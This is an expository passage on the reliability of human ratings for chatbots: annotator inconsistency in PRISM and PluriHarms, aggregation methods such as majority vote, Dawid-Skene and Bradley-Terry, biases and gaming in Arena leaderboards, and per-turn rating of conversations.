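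The reported rates also depend heavily on what the researchers counted. In the main text, they report large inconsistencies in more than 5% of annotators, while in a robustness check they find them in 54.9% of 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM. Many of those pairs may be different replies to the same message. PRISM participants scored up to four replies to their opening message and two to each later one, which produces roughly 60,000 such pairs. The researchers found a similar number, 60,557, at their loosest similarity threshold. If these are the same pairs, someone who gave a good reply 80 and a bad one 40 would count as inconsistent.

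A stricter analysis included only cases where the participant, message, reply and model were all the same. The ratings in these 44 cases differed by an average of 35 points, and the researchers sorted the cases into four categories by hand.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
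| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, and improving the questions that produce constructed preferences. For measurement artefacts, such as a high score from someone who hasn't read the reply, they recommend a better task or better screening. They would give full weight in training only to genuine preferences.

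The 57% figure comes only from 44 cases chosen because their scores conflicted, so it doesn't mean that most ratings are non-attitudes. The researchers don't count how often participants scored identical replies consistently, and they acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are.

The researchers found that all 18 inconsistencies on generic messages, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes. They treat this as support for their categories, but it adds little evidence because their coding rules already linked generic messages to non-attitudes.

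Some of these cases may not involve any change over time. After the opening message, PRISM showed participants two replies from the same model, which could be identical. One participant gave scores of 100 and 50 to a reply that mentioned their interest in investing. The same exchange is unlikely to have happened twice, so the participant probably saw both copies at once and may have scored one higher just to pick a winner.

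The greeting is better evidence, because three scores for one model's reply couldn't all have come from a single turn. But the differences may reflect how the person used the slider more than what they thought of the reply. Someone could find the greeting adequate every time, yet score it 50 once for being ordinary and 100 another time for having no faults, though the 10 is harder to explain. Even with such inconsistent scores, the same person might reliably prefer that greeting to an insult.

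### Harm ratings in PluriHarms

In *PluriHarms*, the source of the second dataset, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 crowdworkers rate the same 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). They deliberately included many borderline prompts. The crowdworkers saw only the prompts, with no chatbot replies, so their ratings are not preferences between replies. Someone may be unsure whether a request deserves a 40 or a 70 but know exactly which of two answers to it they prefer.

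No annotator rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts. For the three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", but 0 to a request for a plan to change boron levels while "suppressing automatic shutdown mechanisms".

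| Pair judged equivalent | Average ratings | Differences over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating a reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |

The average for the reactor prompts shifted by about 15 points, as it would if the wording affected many annotators in the same direction. For the app prompts, large individual differences almost cancelled out in the average. That looks more like noise, or annotators reading the prompts in different ways, than a shared framing effect.

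It is also debatable whether the app prompts are equivalent. One asks how a researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", and the other has no such condition. In a pair about self-injury, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a stated wish to avoid harm as a good reason for a lower rating. They list as a limitation that a single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

For the other four pairs, the researchers decided which prompt was more harmful, but in 7.9% of cases an annotator rated the other prompt more than 15 points higher. One annotator gave 100 to a prompt about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. This is harder to explain as a reasonable difference in interpretation, although the annotator may have misread a prompt or reversed the scale.

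### The 18.6% of labels that flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. Their measure of inconsistency here isn't based on repeated or equivalent items. They grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy, and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / average variance of random sets of that person's ratings.

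Measuring consistency by how little an annotator's ratings vary within a theme can penalise careful annotators. Suppose five privacy prompts become steadily more serious. One annotator rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and another rates all five 80. The second looks perfectly consistent, although the first may have paid more attention to the differences between prompts.

Annotators with below-median ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the other half. Removing either half would shift the overall average by only half that gap, or about 6.6 points, but Ghafouri and colleagues describe the full 13.2 points as the shift that filtering causes.

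The study then simulated small evaluations by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a majority vote, with 50 as the cut-off for "harmful". Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the label for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11 (7.3%). The headline figure of 18.7% seems to add the two counts, although nobody would apply both filters at once. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators would flip 11.3% of the labels.

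Even that figure needs to be compared with results from randomly chosen halves of the annotators, because some labels would flip anyway, especially in a dataset with so many borderline prompts. A flipped label also doesn't show which version was right. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering improves reward models.

### Inattention and random noise

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the inconsistent annotators were paying attention. They note that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and that those who remained could tell clearly harmless prompts from clearly harmful ones. They reason that inattention should have affected ratings of the obvious prompts too, not just the reworded ones.

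The Goldman Sachs pair supports them to some extent. The rate of large differences was 5.0% there and 24.2% on the reactor prompts, but the two should have been about the same if annotators had been equally careless throughout. Attention can still vary within a task. Someone who passes every check may skim a technical prompt about boron, or read it carefully without knowing what boron does in a reactor. In the second case, the rating would be similar to the survey answers Converse found from people with no real opinion.

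A second objection is that reward models already allow for noise. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that if someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it. They are also open to better noise models. But they reply that a standard model can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, and that some errors aren't random because they depend on wording or position.

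The reactor prompts are more worrying than the app prompts if the two reactor requests really are equivalent, because adding annotators doesn't remove a shared reaction to wording.

### Building repeats into an evaluation

Researchers can check individual annotators by asking them to rate some items twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) calls this self-consistency monitoring and compares it with checking annotators against an expert. Repeated items gave more accurate estimates over a wide range of sample sizes, especially when preferences were close to evenly split. On such pairs, a careful annotator may disagree with the expert for good reasons but should usually agree with their own earlier answer.

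Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a later session. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to find someone who answers almost at random, but not to rank ordinary annotators. A person whose long-run consistency is 68% could easily score from 50% to 85% on 20 repeats.

Having annotators rate the same responses twice can't reveal a misunderstanding that they repeat each time. If one annotator always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may rate consistently while judging different qualities. Researchers would have to ask annotators how they understood the word to discover the difference.

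## Combining ratings into verdicts and rankings

Suppose five annotators compare two replies, A and B, and three choose A. A developer can count the votes, average any scores the annotators gave, give more weight to the more reliable annotators or keep all five answers. To rank chatbots, the developer has to combine thousands of such results.

### Majority votes and averages

A majority vote works well when each item has a right answer and annotators make independent mistakes. If each annotator is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability

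p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The first term is the probability that all three are right, and the second is the probability that exactly two are. With p = 0.8, the total is 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

| Each annotator is right | Majority of three is right | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 89.6% | 94.2% |
| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 68.3% |

Voting helps much less when annotators do only slightly better than guessing. Matching one annotator who is right 80% of the time takes a majority vote of 17 annotators who are each right 60% of the time. For preferences, "right" can only mean choosing the reply that most people would choose on reflection, so the calculation makes less sense where tastes differ.

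Unlike a majority vote, an average can take into account how strongly annotators prefer a reply. Suppose three annotators find reply A slightly better and two find reply B much better. A wins the vote, but if a slight preference counts as 1 and a strong one as 2, with preferences for B counted as negative, the average is (3 − 4) / 5 = −0.2, which favours B. This assumes that a strong preference is worth exactly two slight ones and that all annotators mean the same thing by "much better". Averages also hide disagreement, since an average score of 3 out of 5 can come from all 3s or from an even mix of 1s and 5s.

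### Mistakes that annotators share

The figures in the table hold only if annotators make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that each annotator is right 95% of the time on three quarters of the items, but only 35% of the time on the rest, where a confident tone leads most of them to miss a wrong date. Their overall accuracy is still 80%.

A majority of five is then right on 99.9% of the easy items and 24% of the misleading ones, or 81% overall. That is barely better than a single annotator and far below the 94.2% in the table. With hundreds of annotators, accuracy would fall to 75%, because the majority would be wrong about nearly every misleading item.

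### Weighting annotators by their error rates

If some annotators are more careful than others, their votes should count for more. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's error rates without knowing the right answers. It has four steps:

1. Make a first guess at each item's answer, such as the share of annotators who chose A.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and estimate how often each annotator says A when the answer is A and how often when it is B. Also estimate how common each answer is.
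3. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 uses Bayes' rule:

P(the answer is k) ∝ π_k × θ_1k × θ_2k × …

Here π_k is how common answer k is, and θ_jk is the probability that annotator j would give the label they gave if the correct answer were k. Suppose A and B are equally common, one annotator is right 90% of the time, and two others are right 60% of the time. The first says A and the other two say B. The product for A is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the product for B is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A therefore has a probability of 0.144 / 0.180 = 80%, even though most of the annotators chose B.

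The method also corrects for an annotator's habit of favoring one answer, because it estimates separate error rates for items where A is better and items where B is better. An annotator might say A on 95% of the items where A is better, but also on half of those where B is better. Their vote for A then nearly doubles the odds that A is better, while their vote for B raises the odds that B is better tenfold.

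Each annotator has to rate many items that others also rate, or the estimated error rates will be very imprecise. A bigger problem is that the method measures reliability by agreement. If most annotators fall for the confident tone, the one person who checks the dates will look unreliable and lose influence. A developer can reduce this problem by including some items with known answers. Those items don't help an annotator with unusual tastes, whose answers will look like errors however carefully they read.

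### Keeping every answer

A developer can record the full distribution of ratings instead of choosing a winner, for example that 60% of annotators chose A, 30% chose B and 10% declared a tie. This preserves the difference between a narrow result and a unanimous one. However, the usual three to five annotators give only a rough estimate of the distribution. If three out of four choose A, the share of all potential annotators who would choose A could be anywhere from about 30% to 95%.

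Majority labels discard this information before a reward model sees it. Zhang and colleagues, whose work on diverging preferences compared MultiPref and HelpSteer2, trained one reward model on the majority's answer to each pair and another on every annotator's answer. They then measured how much probability each model gave, on average, to whichever reply it favoured. These are the results for MultiPref:

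| Test pairs | Trained on majority answers | Trained on all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% |
| Most annotators declared a tie | 66% | 58% |
| Annotators diverged | 80% | 66% |
| Annotators had significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% |

The model trained on majority answers was roughly as decisive about divided pairs as about agreed ones (72% compared with 75% on HelpSteer2).

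Training on all the answers fixed part of the problem. On MultiPref, the resulting model's average confidence was 65%, which matched how often it correctly predicted individual annotators' choices. The majority-trained model had an average confidence of 76% but was right only 66% of the time. However, the better-calibrated model's predictions still didn't distinguish divisive pairs from the rest, although it could have given the divisive ones probabilities close to 50%.

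Zhang and colleagues also tried giving each reply a range of possible scores, described by a mean and a variance. The difference between two replies' scores is used to predict how annotators' answers will be distributed. A difference within 0.5 of zero means a tie, and one of at least 1.5 means a significant preference. Suppose two replies have the same mean score. If the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of annotators will declare a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will, and that 45% will have a significant preference for one reply or the other. A model with a single score per reply would make the same prediction in both cases.

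These models predicted annotators' choices about as well as the ordinary ones and were better at identifying pairs that divided annotators. They ranked a divisive pair above one they agreed on 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2, while the ordinary models did so 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The improvement is too small for a developer to rely on the model instead of asking several people.

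### From many comparisons to a ranking

The simplest way to rank chatbots is by win rate, but a chatbot that mostly meets weak opponents will win more often. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, allows for this by giving each chatbot a strength θ:

P(i beats j) = σ(θ_i − θ_j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_i − θ_j))).

Reward models use the same formula, with a score for each reply instead of each chatbot. A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Rankings often convert the strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, on which

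P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j) / 400)).

A 70-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 60%, and a 200-point lead to 76%. Only the differences between scores affect win rates, so a ranking has to fix one chatbot's score as a reference point. The basic formula doesn't account for ties, so Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side.

The model can also compare chatbots that raters never judged side by side. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C equally often, A's odds against C should be 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, a win rate of about 69%. This inference fails if C is good at the kind of request that A handles badly, because a single score per chatbot can't capture such differences. The method also requires a chain of comparisons connecting every chatbot to every other.

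### Careless votes and biased votes

Suppose chatbot A would beat chatbot B in 60% of careful votes, but 20% of voters click at random. A's win rate falls to 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 58%, and its lead shrinks from 70 Elo points to 56. Random votes that affect all comparisons equally pull every win rate towards 50% without changing the expected order, but the developer needs about 56% more votes to detect the smaller gap.

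Careless votes can change the ranking if some chatbots receive a larger share of them than others. Suppose chatbot X beats a common opponent 60% of the time and chatbot Y beats it 62% of the time. If 30% of the votes in Y's comparisons are random and none in X's are, Y's measured win rate falls to 58.4% and X ranks above Y.

A systematic bias can reverse the ranking of two chatbots even when it affects every voter equally. Suppose chatbot A would win 55% of comparisons with chatbot B on content alone, but B uses more formatting, which raises its odds of winning by 30%. A's win rate falls to about 48%, so B ranks higher. Collecting more votes makes this ranking look more certain without correcting the bias.

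### How Arena turns votes into scores

These problems arise in practice on Arena. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains that the same two anonymous chatbots answer a visitor's messages until the visitor votes, and then the site draws new ones. The site had collected about two million votes by October 2024. In *$100M in eight months*, Arena's co-founder Angelopoulos reported over 82 million votes and more than 10 million monthly visitors in mid-2026.

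In March 2026 Arena also began collecting votes by converting 10% of its direct chats, where the visitor had been talking to a single chatbot, into battles between two randomly chosen ones. These votes have counted towards the rankings since 12 May, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. The requests in these battles are longer and harder, and the voter can't declare a tie.

Arena found two biases in the new votes. People favoured the reply on the left, and they favoured chatbots from the developer whose chatbot had written the earlier replies. It corrected for both by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

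log-odds(i beats j) = θ_i − θ_j + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂.

Here x₁ records which reply was on the left, and x₂ records which chatbot, if either, shared a developer with the earlier replies. The computer estimates β₁ and β₂ from the votes. If people choose the left-hand reply more often regardless of its content, β₁ accounts for that advantage, so it isn't counted as part of the chatbots' strengths.

Arena adjusts for style in the same way, according to LMArena's FAQ. The extra terms record how the two replies differ in features such as length and formatting, and the adjusted scores estimate how the chatbots would compare if those features were equal. The adjustment can remove too much. If a reply is longer because it answers a part of the question that the other ignores, the adjustment attributes some of the credit for that answer to length. Adjusting for position is safer, since whether a reply appears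 on the left or right doesn't affect its quality.

The overall ranking may be a poor guide to how chatbots perform in long conversations. Arena has published a multi-turn ranking, which uses only votes on conversations with more than one user message. If these made up about 11% of Arena's votes, as they do on Compar:IA, the multi-turn ranking's confidence intervals would be about three times as wide as the overall ranking's. Multi-turn votes are also ambiguous, because the voter may have judged the latest reply or the whole conversation.

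Some of Arena's newer scores depend less on votes. In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that combines human preference with factual accuracy, which should help with errors that voters miss. Later that month, it added automatic scores for new chatbots that don't yet have enough human votes.

### How few votes can change first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking. Checking every set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two chatbots, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. They ran the same test on basketball results for comparison.

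| Ranking | Results removed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, model judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, model judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In both of the decisive Chatbot Arena votes, a second-place version of GPT-4 lost to a chatbot ranked below 40th. Such upsets affect scores unusually strongly. If the Bradley–Terry model gives a chatbot a 95% chance of winning, a loss affects its score 19 times as much as a win does.

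These were the two most damaging votes in the dataset, and removing two at random would almost never have changed the leader. The result mainly shows that two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied. Their swapping places wouldn't matter to a reader who treated them as tied, but a developer who advertised having the top-ranked chatbot would be claiming too much.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's rankings were more robust because it used experts and 80 carefully written questions. That may be part of the reason, but MT-bench also compared only six models, and rankings are generally harder to overturn when the scores are further apart. On MT-bench, rankings based on human judgments were more robust than those based on the model judge's, while on Chatbot Arena neither kind was consistently more robust.

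Small gaps remain common. In November 2026, seventh place led tenth by two points, which corresponds to a win rate of 50.3%. A 95% interval based only on direct comparisons between two such chatbots would need roughly 116,000 of them to exclude an even split.

### Careless and dishonest voters

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) tested how careless voters could affect Arena's ranking. They took about 55,000 published votes on 64 models, replaced some with random votes and recalculated the ranks of three models.

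| Model | Original rank | 5% random votes | 10% random votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 36 | 38 | 41 |

Two models moved by five places, apparently by chance. Llama-2-13b-chat fell when 5% of votes were random and rose when 10% were. The three models together appeared in fewer than a tenth of the comparisons, so their scores were already fairly uncertain. The experiment is better evidence that middle ranks were imprecise than that careless voting favours particular models.

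Dishonest votes do more harm because they all shift ratings in the same direction. When Zhao and colleagues simulated a campaign that supplied 10% of the votes, each of the three models rose by at least four places. Arena has used bot detection, vote limits and checks for unusual voting patterns, but the researchers found these defences too weak.

Disagreement with other voters is a poor way to identify bad voters. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to judge answers to open-ended questions, with no time limit and a chance to ask for clarification. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, depending on the models and the criterion. A filter based on agreement would probably have removed some of these conscientious students. The researchers suggest comparing the overall model ranking implied by each person's votes, since people who disagree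 about single replies tend to agree more about which models are better. This would only work for people who vote often.

### Private testing and unequal access

A ranking can also be unfair even when every voter is honest. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined two million Arena comparisons involving 243 models. They found that some developers had privately tested many unreleased versions and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

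Choosing the best of several scores exaggerates a chatbot's strength, because the version with the highest score was probably lucky as well as good. Singh and colleagues showed this by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. Four other models ranked between them, so a developer who published only the higher score would have gained several places by luck.

Their simulation of the effect is less helpful. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objected that the size of the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrived. It also pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals.

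Arena's estimate is plausible for luck alone. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about six points, and the luckiest of 50 identical chatbots would score about 14 points too high. But the versions a developer tests usually differ. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Any part of that gap that comes from voters actually preferring one version would persist after release. Arena considers such testing a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. It's still an unfair advantage if some developers don't know they can do it, and the version Arena's voters prefer may not be the best one for other users.

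The two sides also disagreed about who had access to the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. Arena objected to their figure of under 9% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Most of that dispute is about definitions, because the lower figure covered only fully open-source models. The researchers separately attributed 29.7% to models with public weights that aren't fully open-source. Together these come to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

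Access to Arena data matters because developers can train on it. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so it can't show how much the trained model would gain in human votes. The experiment still shows that training on Arena-style requests helps with similar ones, though Singh and colleagues found little benefit on other tasks.

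Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, addresses some of these complaints. It lets any developer test several versions, as far as capacity allows, and marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model gets enough new votes after release. The new votes correct for scores that were high by luck. Arena also reweights votes so that showing some chatbots more often doesn't bias the scores, although scores based on fewer votes are still less certain. But it still shares the results of private tests only with the developer, although Singh and colleagues had asked it to publish all of them.

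### From votes to agent sessions

Many people now use chatbots as agents that write code, search the web and produce documents. Choosing between two replies doesn't suit a task with dozens of steps. In June 2026 Arena launched a separate ranking, Agent Arena, which doesn't use pairwise votes. Arena counted 160,480 agent tasks in one week.

Arena randomly chooses which language model runs each session, so no model gets easier tasks except by chance. It then compares each model's average result with the average across all models. If users confirmed success in 70% of one model's tasks and 64% of tasks overall, that model would score six points above average.

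Arena's results originally came from five signals. Three depended on users: whether they marked the task a success, whether they praised or complained about the work, and whether they accepted the agent's attempts to fix mistakes. The other two counted technical failures. Arena now combines four signals, three of which still depend on users.

Choosing these signals is as hard as choosing a question for annotators. The score for fixing mistakes originally covered only the agent's response to a correction, so an agent that rarely needed correcting got no credit for that. Collecting more sessions would not have fixed this flaw. In September 2026, Arena changed the definition to count every turn it could judge.

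The new ranking is also more affected than pairwise votes by voters' rising standards, because someone who marks a task as a success is judging one agent against their own standard. Chen and colleagues found that even the same voters became harsher towards unchanged chatbots, with their share of "both are bad" votes rising by 1.9 percentage points a month. An agent rated mainly in the autumn could therefore look worse than an equally good one rated in the summer. Arena reduces this risk by giving recent sessions more weight.

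Chen and colleagues tested another solution on the older votes. They used changes in the ratings of other unchanged chatbots to estimate how much harsher voters had become each month, then subtracted that amount. The correction reduced the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points to 0.19. Agent Arena could do the same by keeping a few unchanged agents in the random draw.

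## Rating each reply within a conversation

Per-turn rating avoids the ambiguity of Arena's multi-turn votes because annotators judge each reply separately. They either judge possible next replies in a prepared conversation or chat with two chatbots at once and choose between the two replies at every turn.

### Replies to a fixed history

The first procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher takes an existing conversation and cuts it off just before one of the assistant's turns.
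2. Each chatbot under test writes the next reply.
3. Annotators read the history and judge the replies, either one at a time or in pairs.
4. The researcher puts the original reply back, moves to the next turn and repeats the process.

Several people can judge each reply, so researchers can measure inter-annotator agreement. But they can't use this procedure to test how a chatbot handles its own earlier mistakes.

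A shared history can also favour some chatbots over others. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, had one model write every reply except the last, which a second model wrote. They compared the second model's score with its score when it had written every reply itself. They tried all 72 ordered pairings of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two automatically scored tests. The two scores differed by a statistically significant amount for 16 pairings on one test and 18 on the other, whereas chance alone would produce about four on each.

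On one of these tests, CoQA, models answer ten questions about a passage. DeepSeek-V3.2 led Claude Haiku 4.5 by five points when each had written its own earlier answers. When both continued from GPT-5-nano's answers, Haiku led by 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. DeepSeek did worse with GPT-5-nano's history than with any of the other seven, but an evaluation that used that history would have missed the five-point gap. The scores measure word overlap with a correct answer, so they don't show how much human ratings would change.

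An older study, *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021), did use human judges. It compared four question-answering systems on prepared conversations and in 1,446 live ones. GraphFlow beat BERT on the prepared conversations, where the history contained the correct earlier answers, but did slightly worse in live conversations (81.0% of answers correct, against 82.6%). The scoring method also differed, so the history may not explain the whole reversal.

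Li and colleagues then kept the automatic scoring but replaced the correct earlier answers with each system's own. All four scores fell, by 6.5 to 15.3 points, and GraphFlow dropped from third place to last. However, some of the prepared questions stopped making sense. One was "Did he retire after his mumps diagnosis?", though the system hadn't mentioned mumps. In a sample of 100 conversations, 23% of questions had become invalid, so a researcher can't solve the problem just by replaying the same user messages to every chatbot.

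### UPHELD

UPHELD is a large, recent dataset of fixed-history ratings. To build it, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, 2026) hired professional writers to write everyday conversations, such as a customer cancelling a subscription or a chef guiding a beginner through a recipe. Nine models then wrote alternatives to the writers' replies. As a check, the researchers added a reworded version of the writer's reply and a random reply. Five annotators judged each candidate reply alongside the conversation history and the writer's original, without knowing who had written either reply.

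| Question | Scale |
|---|---|
| Does the candidate give roughly the same information as the writer's reply? | 1 to 5 |
| Does it sound like the same person? | Three levels |
| Is it a reasonable way to continue the conversation? | Yes or no |

The first two questions measure resemblance to a human reply, which isn't the same as preference. Under the instructions, a candidate that contained everything in the writer's reply plus further relevant detail could score at most 3 for content. In one conversation, a student asks how much money Janet has left after spending three dollars and getting some back. The writer's reply gives the answer, $3.50, and offers to explain it. The model's reply reaches the same answer step by step. One annotator called the model's reply reasonable but gave it 2 out of 5 for content and the lowest score for style, though many students would probably have preferred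 it.

Subasic and colleagues say people tended to prefer GPT-3.5's replies to GPT-4o's, but the team never asked them which reply was better. GPT-4o's replies were wordier, so they may have been less similar to the writers' replies. Similarly, a model the team had trained on other UPHELD conversations scored about 40% higher than older models on content and style, but reasonableness scores barely differed between models.

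In a pilot study, the researchers asked annotators which of two replies was more reasonable, but the annotators struggled to rank them consistently when both made sense. The researchers concluded that forcing a choice would add noise and lower agreement, so they used a yes-or-no question instead. This is plausible, although the paper gives no agreement figures for the pilot. But every model scored above 80% on the yes-or-no question, so the answers do little to show which of two good models is better. A comparison with a tie option might have avoided both problems.

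The paper gives different totals for the size of its dataset. Its main description lists 800 conversations with 9,203 turns, 30,715 sets of labels and 153,578 individual labels. The last two figures are roughly consistent, since five annotators for each of 30,715 candidate replies would give 153,575 labels. The abstract mentions over 36,000 annotations and over 30,000 expert-written turns. The 30,000 probably refers to the candidate replies, though most of those came from models. The 36,000 matches an appendix table that lists 36,873 comparisons, and the paper doesn't explain the extra 6,158. The same table lists only 53 conversations, so the main description seems more reliable.

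All five annotators agreed on about 25% of items, and the average Cohen's kappa was 0.33. Five people are less likely to all agree than two are. On a yes-or-no question, if each annotator gave the more common answer 76% of the time, all five would agree on about 25% of items, but any two would agree on 64%, which is within the usual range for single replies.

Agreement also varied with the question. In the paper's appendix, 70% to 90% of items, depending on the scale, had at least some agreement, meaning that one score was more common than the others. Reasonableness was a yes-or-no question with five raters, which always produces a majority, so its figure should be 100%. Either some labels were missing or the researchers used a stricter definition of agreement to calculate that range. Agreement was highest on the reworded and random replies, where the right answers were most obvious.

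### How much history annotators see

Rereading a long conversation for every reply slows annotators down, so researchers sometimes show them only part of it. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024), in *Context Does Matter*, tested how this affects ratings. They asked crowdworkers whether replies from 40 conversations, in which one person recommended films to another, were relevant and how useful they were. Three people judged each reply on each question. The researchers varied how much of the earlier conversation the crowdworkers saw, and sometimes replaced it with a short cue.

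| What annotators saw of the earlier conversation | Kappa for relevance | Kappa for usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Part of it | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| All of it | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| The user's first message stating a request or preference | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| A summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| The user's request as described by GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Annotators gave more positive ratings when they saw less of the conversation history, probably because they had less evidence against a reply. More history seemed to help annotators agree about relevance, but the full history lowered agreement about usefulness. When rating usefulness, annotators also saw the user's next message, which could conflict with earlier ones. For example, a user might mention a film, and then say they planned to watch it after the recommender suggested it. Some annotators might call that suggestion useful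 and others redundant.

With only 40 conversations, each kappa has a margin of error of very roughly 0.2, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. But usefulness labels given with no history matched those given with the full history only 15% of the time. Random answers on a three-point scale would match about a third of the time, so the history must have shifted the labels in a consistent direction.

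Siro and colleagues suggest that the user's first statement of a preference can often replace the full history. Annotators agreed most on both questions when they were shown that statement, which worked well for the film conversations because users rarely changed their minds. It would work badly for Dana, who mentions dairy only in her second message. Annotators who saw only her first message might all approve the list with butter.

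Even with the full history, an annotator can't see what a reply leads to. In *Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025), two annotators compared pairs of replies that an algorithm had already ranked by how the conversation was likely to develop. When the annotators differed from the algorithm, they often declared a tie. The researchers suggest that people couldn't foresee the later conversation. The algorithm may also have ranked replies by differences that wouldn't matter to a real user. But some replies do help only later. If a chatbot had begun by asking Dana about allergies, an annotator might have marked it down for not suggesting a meal.

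### Choosing replies in a live conversation

In the second procedure, the annotator takes part. Smith and colleagues ran it as follows:

1. The worker receives a short character description to role-play, and the conversation opens with "Hi!"
2. Two chatbots each write a reply, and the worker sees both in random order.
3. The worker picks the better reply and explains the choice.
4. The chosen reply becomes part of the conversation, and the other disappears.
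5. The worker writes the next message, and both chatbots answer it from the same history.

The conversation ended after six choices. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, crowdworkers made about four choices per conversation, and the researchers used these choices to train reward models and calculate Elo scores.

In a live conversation, each choice affects what comes next. Suppose Dana has to choose between a mushroom lasagne and a chickpea curry. If she picks the lasagne, she will mention that one of her guests can't eat dairy. If she picks the curry and it contains no dairy, she may never bring it up, and neither chatbot will have to deal with it.

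The instructions given to raters can also steer conversations. Bai's crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply in one task, which tended to improve the conversations, and the more harmful reply in another, which tended to make them worse. Conversations that always continue from the better reply give little evidence of how a chatbot recovers from a bad one.

Annotators who start with the same message soon have different conversations, which makes agreement hard to measure after the first turn. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues supplied some of the opening prompts themselves, which let them collect choices from at least ten people for each of 2,582 prompts. Annotators wrote all the later messages, so two people rarely judged the same later replies.

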